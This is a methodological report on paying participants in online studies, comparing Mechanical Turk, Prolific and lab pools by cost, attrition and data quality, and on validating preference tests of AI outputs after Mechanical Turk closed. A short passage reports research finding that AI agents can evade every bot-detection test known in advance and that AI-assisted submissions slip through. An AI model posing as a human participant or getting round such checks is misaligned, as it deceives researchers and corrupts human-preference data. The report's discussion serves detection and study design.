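Higher pay attracts more people to an online study and keeps more of them to the end, but it improves their answers only in some experiments, and usually not by much. Mechanical Turk charged lower fees than Prolific, but by two estimates, each usable participant cost about twice as much on Mechanical Turk.

### How each pool pays

Labs pay in cash, vouchers or course credit, sometimes because the university allows nothing else. The amount seems to have little effect on recruitment. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?* (2024) describes an email campaign that offered 1,734 people between $5 and $15 to come to a lab. The amount offered had no detectable effect on how many came. In another of the paper's experiments, at a different university, raising the offer from $7 to $15 made no significant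 difference either.

On Prolific, the researcher sets a fixed reward, which must come to at least £6 or $8 an hour, though the company recommends at least £9 or $12. Prolific then adds a fee, which *What is your pricing?* lists as a third of the reward for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies, so a $12 reward costs a university $16. The fee also applies to bonuses, but filters and representative samples cost nothing extra. Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time participants actually take, so a researcher who underestimates the length of a test may have to top up everyone's pay.

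Mechanical Turk let requesters set almost any price, and its fee was 20% in the survey by Douglas and colleagues. Under the platform's *Participation Agreement*, workers were independent contractors and received their earnings in a US bank account or as an Amazon gift card. As contractors, they had no right to a minimum wage (Academe Blog, *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, 2021).

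### What Mechanical Turk workers earned

*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that the median worker earned about $2 an hour and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The estimate counts unpaid time, such as searching for tasks and doing work that requesters later rejected. The hourly rate for an individual study could therefore be much higher than what workers actually earned. For example, a five-minute task that paid $1 would offer $12 an hour, but a worker who spent ten minutes finding it would earn only $4 an hour.

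Some researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers well. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), a study of text from language models, paid its annotators $16 an hour, more than the $12 Prolific participants received in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026).

A fixed reward also pays careful people less per hour. If a test pays $2, someone who takes 20 minutes earns $6 an hour, while someone who clicks through in five earns $24. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that flat rates encourage speed over accuracy for this reason. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one worker said that colleagues facing an underpaid task "will probably rush through".

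### Does higher pay buy better answers?

The clearest evidence that pay can change the data comes from Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone received $0.50. Some also received a guaranteed $1 bonus, while others received the bonus only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found.

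Each bonus led workers to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, a modest gain for up to three times the pay. The conditional bonus cost less because the researchers paid it only to workers who reached the target.

Ho and colleagues also told some workers that they would receive the basic payment as long as they found at least one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. The researchers infer that workers normally feared rejection and worked harder to avoid it. So even a fixed payment on Mechanical Turk acted partly as a reward for quality.

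In further experiments with other tasks, a conditional bonus helped only where people who spent longer also did better work. A researcher can check for this in a pilot study by comparing time spent with accuracy on questions that have known answers. This probably matters for preference tests, because reading a long answer more carefully can reveal a contradiction, while looking longer at two portraits may add little.

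Other experiments found that pay mainly affected whether people stayed in a study. Auer and colleagues gave 359 Mechanical Turk workers a questionnaire of about half an hour and invited them to repeat it later. They varied the payment for each part, so that average earnings ranged from $1.11 to $10.27 an hour. Only 18% of the lowest-paid group came back, compared with 70% of the highest-paid group.

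Pay had no significant effect on the number of attention checks workers passed. They passed about 4.5 out of five on average, which left little room for improvement. Workers with higher initial pay answered the personality questions more consistently across the two sessions, but their answers on the cognitive test were not significantly more consistent. Auer and colleagues conclude that pay had no convincing effect on quality overall.

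*Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) compared advertised pay of $7.25 and $14.50 an hour for a half-hour study on Prolific. Depending on the instructions, 36% to 44% of participants in the low-paid groups dropped out, compared with about 23% in the high-paid groups. Pay also correlated weakly (0.16) with accuracy in two simple learning games.

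Prolific cites this experiment as evidence that higher pay improves data. The experiment provides good evidence that higher pay reduces dropout, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy, because the correlation includes only people who stayed, and many more of the low-paid participants had left. Prolific also has a commercial interest in higher rewards, since its fee is a percentage of them.

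Very low pay can attract almost no one. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that a long learning task paying $0.25 recruited one person in 12 hours. Even when pay is high enough to recruit people, it may affect who takes part. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo suggesting that researchers need to offer about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes, and about $16 an hour for half-hour studies, to avoid attracting an unusually narrow group.

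The effect of pay may also depend on the workers' country. Ritchey and colleagues cite two studies in which raising pay to $10 an hour improved the data from workers in India but not from those in the US. Equal pay is also hard to define across countries. When Albert and Smilek repeated their comparison of Prolific and Mechanical Turk, they raised the Mechanical Turk reward because the original amount had matched Prolific's at the exchange rate but not in purchasing power.

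None of these experiments varied pay in a preference test of AI outputs. Their results suggest that doubling a reasonable reward wouldn't make careless participants careful, but a very low reward could cause many careful participants to drop out.

### Bonuses for passing checks

A researcher who wants to reward attention needs questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, looked for such questions in comparisons of chatbot answers. They used a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer, and picked the pairs where its predictions were most certain. On most of the datasets they tried, more than 90% of those predictions matched the human choice.

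They tested these realistic questions against explicit instructions, such as "Please select the first option", with 90 Prolific participants. Participants who answered all the realistic questions correctly also did better on the rest of the task than those who missed at least one. The explicit instructions were worse at separating careful from careless participants, presumably because they were easy to recognise. These results don't show that a bonus makes anyone more careful, because they only compare people who passed the checks with people who failed them.

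Chance also has a large effect on the results of short tests. Suppose a preference test has ten such questions and does not allow ties, and an attentive person answers each question correctly 95% of the time.

| Participant | All 10 correct | At least 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 60% | 99% |
| Attentive half the time, guessing otherwise | 4% | 45% |
| Always guessing | 0.1% | 5% |

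A bonus for a perfect score would be unfair to 40% of attentive people. A bonus for eight correct answers would be fairer, but almost half of the people who guess on every other question would get it too.

More check questions would help, though less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues analysed the case where annotators know the rule and choose their effort accordingly. As the check becomes more accurate, annotators can relax until they are only just good enough to pass, so luck still partly decides who gets the bonus. This uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half. It would shrink exponentially with n if people's effort were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark. The researchers recommend a few tens of check questions, or up to a hundred, which is more than many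 preference tests have in total.

Researchers can instead reward consistency, which doesn't penalise unusual tastes. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), participants repeated some trials of subjective tasks and earned up to $1 extra for giving similar answers. But in a preference test, the researcher would have to swap the positions of the two outputs on the repeat. Otherwise, someone who always clicked left would look perfectly consistent.

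Prolific doesn't count bonuses towards its minimum hourly rate, so researchers can't make up for very low base pay with a large bonus for good work. The gesture experiment paid $3.90 plus a $5.50 bonus for about 20 minutes, which Prolific would allow because the base pay alone came to $11.70 an hour.

### When researchers refuse to pay

Mechanical Turk's Participation Agreement required "good cause" for a rejection, but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. The agreement also gave requesters ownership of the work as soon as a worker had done it, even if the requester later refused to pay. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems workers faced. She worked on the site and became an organiser for Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group.

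The experiment by Ho and colleagues suggests that the threat of rejection made workers more careful. But the threat worked because workers didn't know how good their answers had to be, which also made it hard for them to contest an unfair rejection.

Prolific lets researchers withhold payment for failed attention checks or exceptionally fast answers only under specific conditions, and tells them to keep rejections to a minimum. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), the researchers paid participants whose answers they left out of the final dataset, and refused payment to only one person. They also paid a £3 bonus for high-quality work.

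This separation makes sense for preference tests. A person who ignores a plain instruction to report a video has arguably not done the task, but someone who sees a difference between two identical videos may have made an honest mistake. Researchers can reasonably exclude that answer even when it would be unreasonable to refuse payment for it.

It is harder to decide whether to pay people who leave early. Benbunan-Fich (2023), in *To pay or not to pay*, argues against paying online participants who drop out, because it would put at risk the benefits of those who finish and make the research less valuable. Prolific doesn't charge researchers for people who leave, although researchers can send them a bonus. But if people who leave get nothing, someone who loses interest after 15 of 20 trials has a good reason to click at random through the last five. Partial payment would weaken that reason,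 at some cost to the researcher.

### Three pools on the same budget

In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) asked which pool gives a researcher the most statistical power for a fixed sum. They spent about $1,650 on each of three groups: students in a lab at the University of Pittsburgh, Prolific members and Mechanical Turk workers. Everyone played four short games in which two players each chose whether to cooperate.

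In two of the games, cooperating was better for both players whatever the other one did. In one of these, it earned the player $17 instead of $16, or $12 instead of $10, depending on the other's choice. Anyone who refused had probably not paid attention or not understood. The other two games were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate. The temptation to refuse was weaker in one of them, and earlier lab results suggested that cooperation would rise from about 48% in the other game to 65% in this one. The study tested whether this rise would appear in each pool.

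| | Lab | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 385 | 548 |
| Cost per participant | $22.08 | $4.36 | $3.01 |
| Refused to cooperate when it hurt both players | 11% | 12% | 37% |
| Estimated share who ignored the payoffs | 14% | 19% | 59% |
| Budget for 90% power, if only this share differed | $2,940 | $660 | $1,830 |

The last row assumes that attentive people respond in the same way in every pool. Since random answers shrink the difference that a researcher is trying to detect, a simple formula gives nearly the same proportions:

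cost of the information from one attentive participant = cost per participant / (share who are attentive)²

This comes to about $30 in the lab, $7 on Prolific and $18 on Mechanical Turk. If inattention were the only problem, even the noisy Mechanical Turk sample would have been better value than the lab.

But the lab did best in the main comparison. Its participants cooperated more when the temptation was weaker, as expected, while cooperation rose by only about one percentage point on Prolific and fell slightly on Mechanical Turk. Gupta and colleagues then gave another 125 Prolific members games with much larger differences in temptation. Cooperation ranged from 32% to 58%, a gap of 26 points, compared with the 48 points they would have expected in a lab. For a difference this large, they calculate that 95% power requires a budget of $379 on Prolific and $484 in the lab.

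The weaker response online may be partly due to how participants were paid. Every lab participant received the money from one game, but online participants had only a 10% chance of receiving any. This kept costs close to normal for each platform, but may also have made the exact payoffs seem less important.

The estimates of inattention are more relevant to preference tests than the results on cooperation. But a similar problem could occur with voices or videos if home equipment made differences harder for attentive people to notice. By the formula above, the lab would be better value than Prolific if the preference among attentive Prolific participants were less than about half as strong as in the lab. That might happen with a subtle fault in a synthetic voice, but probably not with an obvious one.

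### Cost per usable participant

When a researcher can identify unusable answers and remove them, the calculation is simpler:

cost per usable participant = (reward + fee) / yield

This example assumes a $10 reward, past fees, and the yields (shares of usable participants) from the memory test by Uittenhove and colleagues.

| | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $10 | $10 |
| Fee | $3 (30%) | $2 (20%) |
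| Yield | 71.3% | 34.7% |
| Cost per usable participant | $18.23 | $34.58 |
| Cost of 100 usable participants | $1,823 | $3,458 |

Prolific's figure would be $18.70 with its 2026 academic fee. Mechanical Turk would have matched the $18.23 only if its yield had been about 66%, or if the reward had been about $5.27 and the lower pay hadn't reduced the yield. Much of Mechanical Turk's reputation for being cheap therefore came from paying people less.

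Douglas and colleagues found a similar gap in actual spending. They paid participants $0.96 on both platforms for a survey of about eight minutes, but each high-quality participant cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk.

Both comparisons depend heavily on the task and the quality criteria. In the gesture experiment, the researchers didn't have to exclude anyone from either platform. At a yield of 100%, the example would cost $13 on Prolific and $12 on Mechanical Turk, so a short test with strictly selected workers could have been slightly cheaper on Mechanical Turk.

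The formula also assumes that the researcher pays everyone. A researcher on Mechanical Turk who rejected all unusable work, and paid neither reward nor fee for it, would have spent only $12 per usable participant. But the rejected workers would have gone unpaid, though some had probably done their best.

### Staff and room time in the lab

A lab pays no platform fee, but it needs a room, equipment and someone to run the sessions. Gupta and colleagues left out the cost of setting up and running their lab, so their $22.08 applies only to a researcher who can use one for free. A fuller formula is:

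cost per usable participant = (reward + staff and room cost per participant) / yield

If each session takes 45 minutes, including preparation, and the assistant and room together cost $35 an hour, they add $26.25 per session. With a $10 reward and the lab yield of 87.6% from the memory test, testing one participant at a time would cost about $41 per usable person. Testing six at once would spread the staff and room costs, bringing the total to about $16 per usable person, less than on Prolific. No-shows would raise both figures, and a listening test for six would also need six sets of headphones and a room where participants don't disturb one another.

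Students who take part for course credit would still cost about $30 each in this example if each session had one student. They can also be slow to recruit. Douglas and colleagues needed a 14-week semester to collect their online student sample, while the paid platforms took days.

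## Which pool should a study use now that Mechanical Turk has closed?

Prolific or a similar panel is a reasonable default for most preference tests. In-person testing is worth its cost when a study needs controlled equipment, very fine distinctions or certainty about who answered. Old Mechanical Turk results are still usable, but they are better evidence of which system people preferred than of how highly people rated it.

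### How the site closed and where researchers went

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and said existing users would not be affected. On 25 August it announced that it would close the site entirely on 30 September, and explained only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". An organiser for the workers' group Turkopticon said the site had been in decline for years and many workers had already moved to competitors, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026).

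According to Amazon Mechanical Turk, former requesters can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, so anyone who needs the dates and payments of an old study has until then to save them. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln requires researchers who were still collecting data on the site to submit a change request to its ethics board, even for low-risk projects (Lee, 2026, *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*).

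No one seems to have counted where researchers went. Researchers who study AI outputs began moving to Prolific well before the closure, as the recent gesture and codec studies show. CloudResearch, which sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, wants researchers to move to its own panel, Connect AI. In *MTurk Has Permanently Closed* (2026), the company says that Connect ranks first for response quality and that its tracker studies detect 100% of AI bots.

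These claims come from a competitor, and the evidence for them is mixed. A 100% detection rate applies only to the bots in those studies, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that an agent could evade every test if its designer knew the tests in advance. CloudResearch also cites the survey by Douglas and colleagues, but its participants in that survey were approved Mechanical Turk workers, not members of Connect.

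The claim about quality has better support. It refers to a comparison of nine online samples with 13,053 participants, first released as the preprint *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*. According to a summary of the preprint on Fabio Giglietto's website, Connect and Prolific were in the top group for attention, effort and honesty, and Mechanical Turk without extra screening was in the bottom group. Connect is therefore a credible alternative to Prolific, though the data come from surveys in 2022 and 2023, not from preference tests.

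### What to look for in an old Mechanical Turk study

Two studies on Mechanical Turk could have very different participants. Five details help a reader judge an old result.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date of data collection | In the surveys by Esch and colleagues, the reliability of workers' answers fell from 0.93 in 2021 to 0.07 in 2024 |
| Worker filters | In the test by Otani and colleagues, Stable Diffusion scored 3.81 for realism among workers with a good record and 2.65 among Masters |
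| Pay | In the experiment by Auer and colleagues, 18% of the lowest-paid workers returned for a second session, compared with 70% of the highest-paid |
| Exclusions | Kucherenko and colleagues excluded 79.5% of workers from one gesture test, while Jonell and colleagues excluded none from a similar one |
| Number of distinct raters | 148 people supplied all 15,000 ratings in the main experiment by Otani and colleagues |

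Data collected before chatbots were common can still be poor. Karpinska and colleagues, for example, reported poor-quality story ratings in 2021. A low exclusion rate can mean that the workers were careful or that the researchers hardly checked their work.

Readers often overlook the number of distinct raters. Otani and colleagues' raters completed about 101 tasks each. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, the design effect would be about 11, and 15,000 ratings would estimate an average score only as precisely as about 1,360 independent ones. The loss is smaller when a study compares two systems, because a generous rater who scores both raises both averages.

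If a dataset includes individual answers with worker IDs, a researcher can repeat some of the checks, such as looking for people whose ratings are unusually high or low. Otani and colleagues point out that such people may simply have rated unusually good or bad images, so they compared each rating with the average for the same image. For example, a worker whose ratings average 2.0 looks harsh, but not if other people gave the same images an average of 2.1. After this correction, fewer workers looked extreme.

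### When a ranking is safer to reuse than a score

Scores on Mechanical Turk depended heavily on who took part, but the order of clearly different systems often didn't. Workers rated photographs above Stable Diffusion's images under every filter Otani and colleagues used, and in Lechler and colleagues' study, workers agreed with experts on the order of the codecs. A researcher could reasonably reuse either ranking, but shouldn't compare a score of 3.8 from an old Mechanical Turk study with a 3.8 from a new Prolific one.

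Even the ranking is sometimes unreliable. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers in the US rated three synthetic voices almost equally, although other listeners heard differences. A clear win on Mechanical Turk is therefore better evidence of a difference than a tie is of equal quality, unless the workers may have used the same shortcut, such as judging clips by file size.

Combining old rankings from different papers is risky too. If one study found that A beat B and another that B beat C, people still may not prefer A to C, especially if the studies asked different questions. For an important decision, it is safer to generate new outputs from the old systems that are still available and test them all together.

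### When to test people in person

In-person testing makes the most sense when every participant has to hear the same sound or see the same picture. Differences in playback volume and screen size may explain some of the disagreements between Mechanical Turk workers and laboratory participants in the speech and video tests. Online, researchers can exclude people using remote desktops and check for headphones, but they can't give everyone the same screen.

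Lechler and colleagues accept that expert laboratories may still be needed for official certification, where different labs have to produce comparable scores. A developer choosing between two versions of a codec mainly needs to know which is better, and online listeners can usually judge that.

Detecting fine differences doesn't always require a lab. On Prolific, the MUSHRA-style tests by Lechler and Balić separated high-quality codecs better than ratings from 1 to 5 did. A researcher whose online test finds no difference should try a more sensitive format before renting a listening room. If the difference is still too small to detect, a pilot run both online and in the lab can show whether preferences are stronger in the lab, and by enough to justify the cost.

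Knowing that a human answered matters most when participants compare text, because an AI agent can read both answers and vote. On Prolific, the risk appears low. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 2,500 Prolific members in the US, the UK and Canada about using AI to help complete studies. Most answered through lists of statements, a method that lets people reveal a sensitive behaviour without admitting to it directly. The researchers conclude that AI-assisted submissions are rare but routinely approved. If so, a high approval rate doesn't show that a participant works without AI.

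A small share of such answers matters mainly when the result is close, or when the votes are meant to measure how well an AI judge agrees with people. In either case, even a modest in-person sample would be valuable if someone supervises the participants and they can't use their phones.

### When Prolific or a similar panel is enough

Prolific is usually good enough for finding out which of two models people prefer when the difference is reasonably clear. In the codec test, its listeners' scores correlated at 0.95 with experts' scores, and in the memory test by Uittenhove and colleagues, its members did about as well as unsupervised students. It also costs less per usable participant than a lab that tests people one at a time.

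A few precautions are easy to add. In the comparison of nine samples, two attention checks near the start of a survey improved data quality without making the sample less representative. Researchers can also use hearing and headphone tests for speech, and a minimum reading time for long texts.

Some studies need a different source of participants:

- Survey panels are better for reaching people aged 80 or over, who were almost absent from Prolific in the comparison by Cohen and colleagues.
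- Experts are better at finding faults that ordinary users miss, as the teachers did with GPT-2's stories. But in the *PrefGen* study, design experts were poor at predicting which images real users liked.
- Specialised platforms may be the only practical way to find speakers of some languages. Naderi, Mittag and colleagues found their German listeners on Clickworker.

In the comparison of nine samples, those with demographic quotas tended to be more representative, but their participants often gave less valid answers. The preprint's summary attributes this largely to phone use. About 70% of participants in the two most representative samples answered on phones, compared with under 10% in the others. A researcher who needs a representative sample for a video test may therefore have to choose between excluding phones and keeping the people who mainly use them.

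### Testing whether two pools agree

A laboratory that plans to move its tests to Prolific can run a bridging study to check whether the move would change its results. It runs the same test in its current pool and on Prolific at about the same time. The clips, trial orders, question, answer options, attention checks and exclusion rules have to be identical, and the hourly pay should be as similar as possible.

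The test should include some pairs of systems that are close in quality, because agreement on easy pairs is weak evidence about harder ones. The researcher should also analyse each pair separately. If Prolific participants are ten points more favourable to A in one comparison and ten points less favourable in another, an overall average would hide both differences.

Comparing the lab with Prolific is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether to switch. To find out why the results differ, the researcher could add a third group of local participants who take the test at home.

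Nobody can run a new bridging study with Mechanical Turk. A researcher could show the original clips from an old study to Prolific members and compare their votes with the old ones, but any difference might come from the date as well as the pool, because people who have spent years using chatbots may judge AI outputs differently than people did in 2020. The original clips are also often unavailable. Nagy and colleagues found that none of the 24 papers on gesture models they examined had released the videos shown to participants. They plan to publish the generated motion and all the votes from their own benchmark, which would make later comparisons much easier.

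### How many people a bridging study needs

To show that two pools agree, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter. If the margin is five percentage points, the test has to rule out a difference of five points or more, in either direction, between the two pools' preference for A. It does so if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

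The number of independent judgements needed in each pool is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the share of votes for A. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%, and z₂ is 1.282 for 80% power if the pools really are identical. When half of the votes go to A, this gives:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,713

With that many judgements in each pool, the confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the observed difference, so the pools pass only if that difference is below about 2.2 points.

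The figure assumes that every judgement comes from a different person. If each participant makes 15 judgements and the design effect is 2.4, as in the earlier example, each pool needs about 4,112 judgements, or roughly 274 people.

| Margin | Independent judgements per pool | Judgements with a design effect of 2.4 | People per pool, 15 judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,758 | 11,420 | 761 |
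| 5 points | 1,713 | 4,112 | 274 |
| 10 points | 429 | 1,030 | 69 |

Jonell and colleagues had 24 people in each pool, too few even for a ten-point margin under these assumptions. A study with 274 people is ambitious but feasible online. The 2023 GENEA Challenge, a large comparison of gesture models, had 1,223 test-takers.

The lab half is harder because 274 people would cost about $4,400 to $11,200, at the $16 to $41 per usable participant in the earlier example. A researcher can save some of this by recruiting fewer people in the lab and more online. With the same design effect in both pools, 200 people in the lab and 435 on Prolific give about the same precision as 274 in each. But the lab group still needs at least about 137 people, however many take part online, because a smaller group's own uncertainty would be too large.

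These numbers are also optimistic, because they hold only if the pools don't differ at all. If the true difference were two points, well within the margin, the same study would have only about a 54% chance of showing equivalence. Restoring 80% power would take about twice as many judgements.

The right margin for differences between pools depends on how the laboratory uses its results. Five points is probably fine if it releases a new model only when at least 65% of people prefer it. If it acts on a 53% preference, five points is too wide, because a smaller difference between pools could reverse the result.

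A failed equivalence test doesn't prove that the pools disagree. An interval from −1 to +6 points, for example, is compatible with no difference and with one larger than the margin. Researchers should fix the margin and the exclusion rules before seeing the data, because afterwards they may be tempted to widen the margin to six points. One option is a registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Does data from students and crowdsourced online platforms measure the same thing?* (2023) is an example from a neighbouring field. Its reviewers accepted the plan in principle after two rounds.

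### What a paper should report about its participants

Many papers leave out the details that readers need to judge a participant pool. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, and 20 of them included human evaluation.

| Detail | Papers reporting it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Question that participants answered | 20 |
| Number of images or prompts tested | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
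| Full instructions | 5 |
| Number of ratings per item | 4 |
| Payment | 3 |
| Requirements for taking part | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Only three of the 20 papers reported using crowdsourcing, and the other 17 didn't report where their raters came from. Nagy and colleagues found similar gaps in gesture research, where papers rarely described participants' demographics.

Otani and colleagues offer a template that covers most of these details, including the platform, the requirements, the payment and the number of distinct raters. Lechler and colleagues add that researchers should report every filter they used. The problems with old Mechanical Turk data suggest also reporting the dates of data collection, the devices participants could use, the attention checks, and the number of people excluded for each reason. Releasing the outputs and the anonymised votes would let others repeat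 the test in a different pool.

Researchers should also avoid calling an online sample representative just because it matches the census on age and sex. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes professional guidance against such claims for panels that people choose to join. Under the same guidance, it is misleading to report a margin of sampling error for these panels. Researchers can still give a confidence interval for a preference, but should explain that it covers chance variation among similar participants, not the difference between them and the general public.

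A short paragraph can hold most of this information. The study in this example is invented:

The researchers recruited 290 people on Prolific between 3 and 5 November 2026. Participants lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language, and used a desktop or laptop with headphones. The researchers set no minimum approval rate. Each person judged 15 pairs of clips and received £4 for a median of 19 minutes, or about £12.60 an hour. The researchers excluded six people who failed both attention checks and three who reported playback problems, leaving 281 people and 4,215 judgements. They calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole participants. The clips, instructions and anonymised votes are available online.
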